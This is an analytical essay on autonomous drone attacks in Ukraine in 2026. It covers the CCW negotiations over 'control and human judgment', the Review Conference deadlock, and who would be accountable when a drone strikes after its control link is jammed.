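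Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said that the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and that they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

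This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Other coverage, such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relays the Times's findings without a second investigation.

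The drone was also less autonomous than "fully autonomous" suggests. Operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out the propane tanks on its final approach. Developers had trained it to recognise the tanks, but it never reached them because it failed to get around a nearby building. On that account, the people died because of a navigation failure, not because the software mistook them for a target.

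A pilot with a working video link might have flown around the building, or seen people nearby and turned away. But the attack might still not have been safe, since the plan was to blow up fuel tanks in a city. The human decision to attack the station created much of the danger, and the lack of a video link removed the last chance to reconsider.

### How common autonomous attacks are

Both attacks came from experiments. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were running their own tests in occupied Crimea. Both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it.

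Earlier research found much the same. The CSIS study of Ukraine's AI sector, based on evidence from 2024, described AI's role as "predominantly supportive and informational" and found no fully autonomous modes in battlefield use. The Bakhmut test, if it happened as reported, was an exception that the study missed or did not count. The CSIS study of autonomous warfare called full autonomy an aspiration and human oversight critical in decisions to attack, although partial autonomy was advancing quickly.

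Software that supports human operators can still work on an enormous scale. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, or roughly 70 an hour, day and night. People may decide on every target, but the software strongly influences what they look at.

The distinction between a drone war and an AI war has held up well. Ukraine's Defence Ministry, which has an interest in a high figure, counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026). The count does not show how many of those drones used AI. The reported deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia total five. The Bakhmut test stayed secret for so long that there may have been others, but nothing suggests that autonomous attacks account for more than a tiny share of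 the killing.

Fontes and Kamminga were also right that the war would bring autonomous weapons closer, though they gave no date or threshold that could have proved them wrong. Their explanation, that the war supplies training data, is less well supported. Years of combat footage probably help software recognise camouflaged vehicles, but a developer can collect pictures of propane tanks without a war. Jamming may be the stronger reason to remove the operator, in which case armies could adopt autonomous weapons before they have the data to make them reliable.

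## Is human control common ground? Treaty talks and accountability, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 Kamminga wrote that about 30 countries wanted a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, that no credible text was in sight, and that states still had much common ground on meaningful human control. The first two statements are out of date. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, and the CCW's expert group had adopted a text by consensus. The claim about common ground is harder to judge, because states agreed on a phrase about human control but interpreted it in opposite ways.

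### How the talks produced a text

In 2023 the members of the CCW told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The vague wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same document. The Netherlands chaired the group, and the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text. Delegates revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

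Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes an early draft, from November 2024, that would have prohibited any weapon that operated without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), still called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but as a way of complying with the laws of war. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This was a concession to states that deny the law already requires human control.

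Support for a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (55%), according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots cited in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). These states are willing to negotiate on a text that prohibits some autonomous weapons and only restricts others, so the figure can't be compared with the earlier count of 30 states that supported a ban.

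### The dispute over word order

An ICRC (2026) working paper summarised the draft that delegates took into their last session, in August 2026. The draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, called for "human judgement and control", and listed measures to put this into practice. It also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the passage on human control, including its demand for oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

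During the session the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", which would require only the judgment to be human, although "human" naturally covers both nouns in the original phrase. Delegates almost certainly saw the difference, judging by the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate. Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that "a machine could control itself". Britain supported the change because it regards human mechanisms as "only one facet" of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Israel supported it because the old phrase might suggest that someone had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan its mission and decide to activate it.

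Ireland wanted the text to state that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment while the system operates. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control. If the law calls for a new judgment at some point during an attack, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

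Norway answers Singapore's objection fairly well, because an interceptor that flies for ten seconds leaves the crew no time for a second judgment, so they need no means of acting on one. Norway cited the 1977 protocol's duty of "constant care" for civilians, which it reads as requiring reassessment when circumstances change. Pakistan added that if a commander's honest prediction before launch were enough, a state could meet the requirement "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards.

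The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the anticipated effects of the attack would be lawful. Norway and Pakistan feared that one determination before launch would be enough. Israel objected for the opposite reason, fearing that the wording required a human determination for every use. The ICRC took a middle position, telling delegates that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control of the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

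### What states agreed on in September 2026

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had stopped the clock on the 4th. The agreed phrase was "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the following week, records in den Bosch describing it as required to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy noted that people could exercise this control directly or indirectly.

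The United States and Russia had insisted on weakening provisions that many states supported, according to Human Rights Watch. The final version dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch also reports that states narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law. In den Bosch's summary suggests a slightly wider scope, because law "applicable in armed conflict" can include human rights law, as Norway had pointed out during the talks.

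The report still contains a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the group had failed to agree on for years. In a United Nations transcript recorded shortly before adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers built it for. It covers a drone that finds its own targets within a category such as armoured vehicles, even if people chose the category. The United States uses a formula that refers to human judgment and avoids the word "control", but it accepted both terms and called the passages explaining them "critical advances in our collective thinking".

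But several states made clear that they thought they had conceded little. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. Russia called human control important but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Austria, which had joined the same consensus, said that humans "must always remain in control". If each government can choose the form of control, a general who approves a drone's search area and an operator who watches it to the end may both satisfy the requirement.

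States therefore agree mostly on a phrase and only a little on its substance. They accept that the laws of war apply, that people must have some role, and that control can be indirect. They don't agree on whether anyone must be able to stop a drone in its fifty-fifth minute of flight. An October 2026 post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk! was aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

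Like Kamminga, Sharing4Good overestimated the common ground. Its 2025 campaign text, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, stated that states "actually share much common ground", including on the need for meaningful human control. That fairly described the treaty's supporters, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a decision.

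### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty, tracked how the wording was weakened. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen still called on states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but both references were gone by half past three.

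States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The talks will continue, but states have not settled whether the aim is binding law, and any member can veto a binding agreement.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, though the case against Russia is better documented. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. In September Russia had said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States had asked for several more years of talks, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, to work out how existing law applies. India also wanted time to deliberate and warned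 against stigmatising new technology. Turkey rejected any use of the text as a step towards a treaty.

The obstacle has changed since Kamminga wrote. Supporters of a treaty now have a text that Human Rights Watch considers a sufficient foundation for negotiations, but they can't make the opponents negotiate. His observation that the biggest military powers preferred guidelines, more research or the status quo still fits Russia and the United States. Løvold concludes that serious states will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. That would avoid the veto, but a treaty without the main producers of these weapons would at first bind mostly countries that don't have them. Some of the argument has moved from how people should control weapons to what weapons may target. On 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called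 for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Who would answer for a strike after the link is lost

Delegates in Geneva often defended human control on grounds of accountability. Panama argued that control was needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a violation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a draft clause stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but insisted that real accountability depends on meaningful human control. In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, in den Bosch explained that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, so some states want new rules to close supposed gaps.

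Suppose a crew sends a drone to search a stretch of road for an hour and attack armoured vehicles. Jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. At minute fifty-five the drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the civilians on board.

The operator could do nothing after the tenth minute. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who followed a lawful order and reported the lost link had neither. The operator might be liable if they had seen buses on the road before the link failed and not reported them, or had launched the drone outside the approved area.

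**The commander** is more exposed legally, because the duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A court or an inquiry would ask whether the commander expected jamming, had recent information about traffic, and could have set the drone to turn back when it lost contact. Allowing an hour's flight over a public road in a heavily jammed area looks like a failure of precaution, but such carelessness is often not enough for a war crimes conviction. Command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they should have prevented, is also hard to apply because it assumes that a human subordinate committed a crime.

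In Geneva, Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a commander who studied the road diligently has done enough, even though nobody could recall the drone. If it also requires capacity, sending a drone that cannot be stopped or turned back may itself be the fault. Norway and Nigeria wanted a further safeguard, a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. That would reduce the damage from repeated mistakes but would not prevent the first attack on a bus.

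**The developer** might have to answer for hiding test results that showed the software confusing buses with troop carriers. Without such misconduct, victims have little chance of redress. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in time of war. Proving a software fault would also be hard. The 2026 report no longer mentions traceability, and Turkey recorded its understanding that the report does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

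**The state** is, in principle, the easiest party to hold responsible. It answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and nobody has to find a guilty individual first. There must still be a breach of the law, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. Families can seldom bring a claim against a foreign state themselves, so they usually depend on their own government to do it. The United States agreed in 1996 to compensate the families of those killed on Flight 655, but did not admit legal liability.

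If everyone took proper care and the drone made a rare error, the deaths may be a lawful accident. That isn't strictly an accountability gap, which requires unlawful harm. A gap exists when the attack was unlawful but fault was so divided among the crew, the commander, the testers and the programmers that none of them knew enough to be blamed. The September report does little to address this. France welcomed the report but listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects still to be settled.

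### Can a weapon without live control be acceptable?

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, whose article relayed the drone maker's account of the test near Bakhmut, argues that current proposals leave an accountability gap when human control is absent. The bus case supports him, because a clause stating that machines cannot bear responsibility rules out blaming the drone but does not mean that anyone had the knowledge and power to prevent the attack.

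The best reply is that people can be responsible for giving up control. A driver who ties down the steering wheel and climbs into the back seat is still responsible for where the car goes. A state could likewise make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly, and name an officer who answers for each launch. This would deal with a commander who ignored the jamming. It works less well if the error came from a software update that a dozen people had each partly checked, because the named officer might then be blamed for a fault he or she could not have discovered.

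A 2026 paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* takes the opposing view that weapons operating without live human control can be permissible. Air defence is an easy case for this view, and a weapon that needs no live link is also harder to disable by jamming. The ICRC wants strict limits, but its statement that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon gives this view some support.

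One objection is that a decision made in advance is only as good as the prediction behind it. When the link fails, the commander also loses a way of learning that the prediction was wrong. The case for permitting such a weapon is therefore weaker the longer it flies unsupervised, and it depends on limits that armed forces actually observe. The ICRC told delegates that limits on targets, duration and area, among other things, were a minimum and should not be treated as optional. It also wanted autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude the propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Israel wanted the list of measures to apply only "where appropriate", and Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Without firm limits, an argument for permitting some weapons could easily be used to justify many others.

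Kamminga takes neither position. He treats accountability as something the Pentagon owes the public, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument would extend it to the individual strike. A defence ministry could publish its principles, report on them every year and still have nobody who could properly answer for the bus. If the argument for permissibility is right, armed forces can act quickly in combat and still take care, provided they do the careful work before launch. But a weapon that nobody can correct in flight depends all the more on testing beforehand, which Kamminga says militaries are in too much of a hurry to do.
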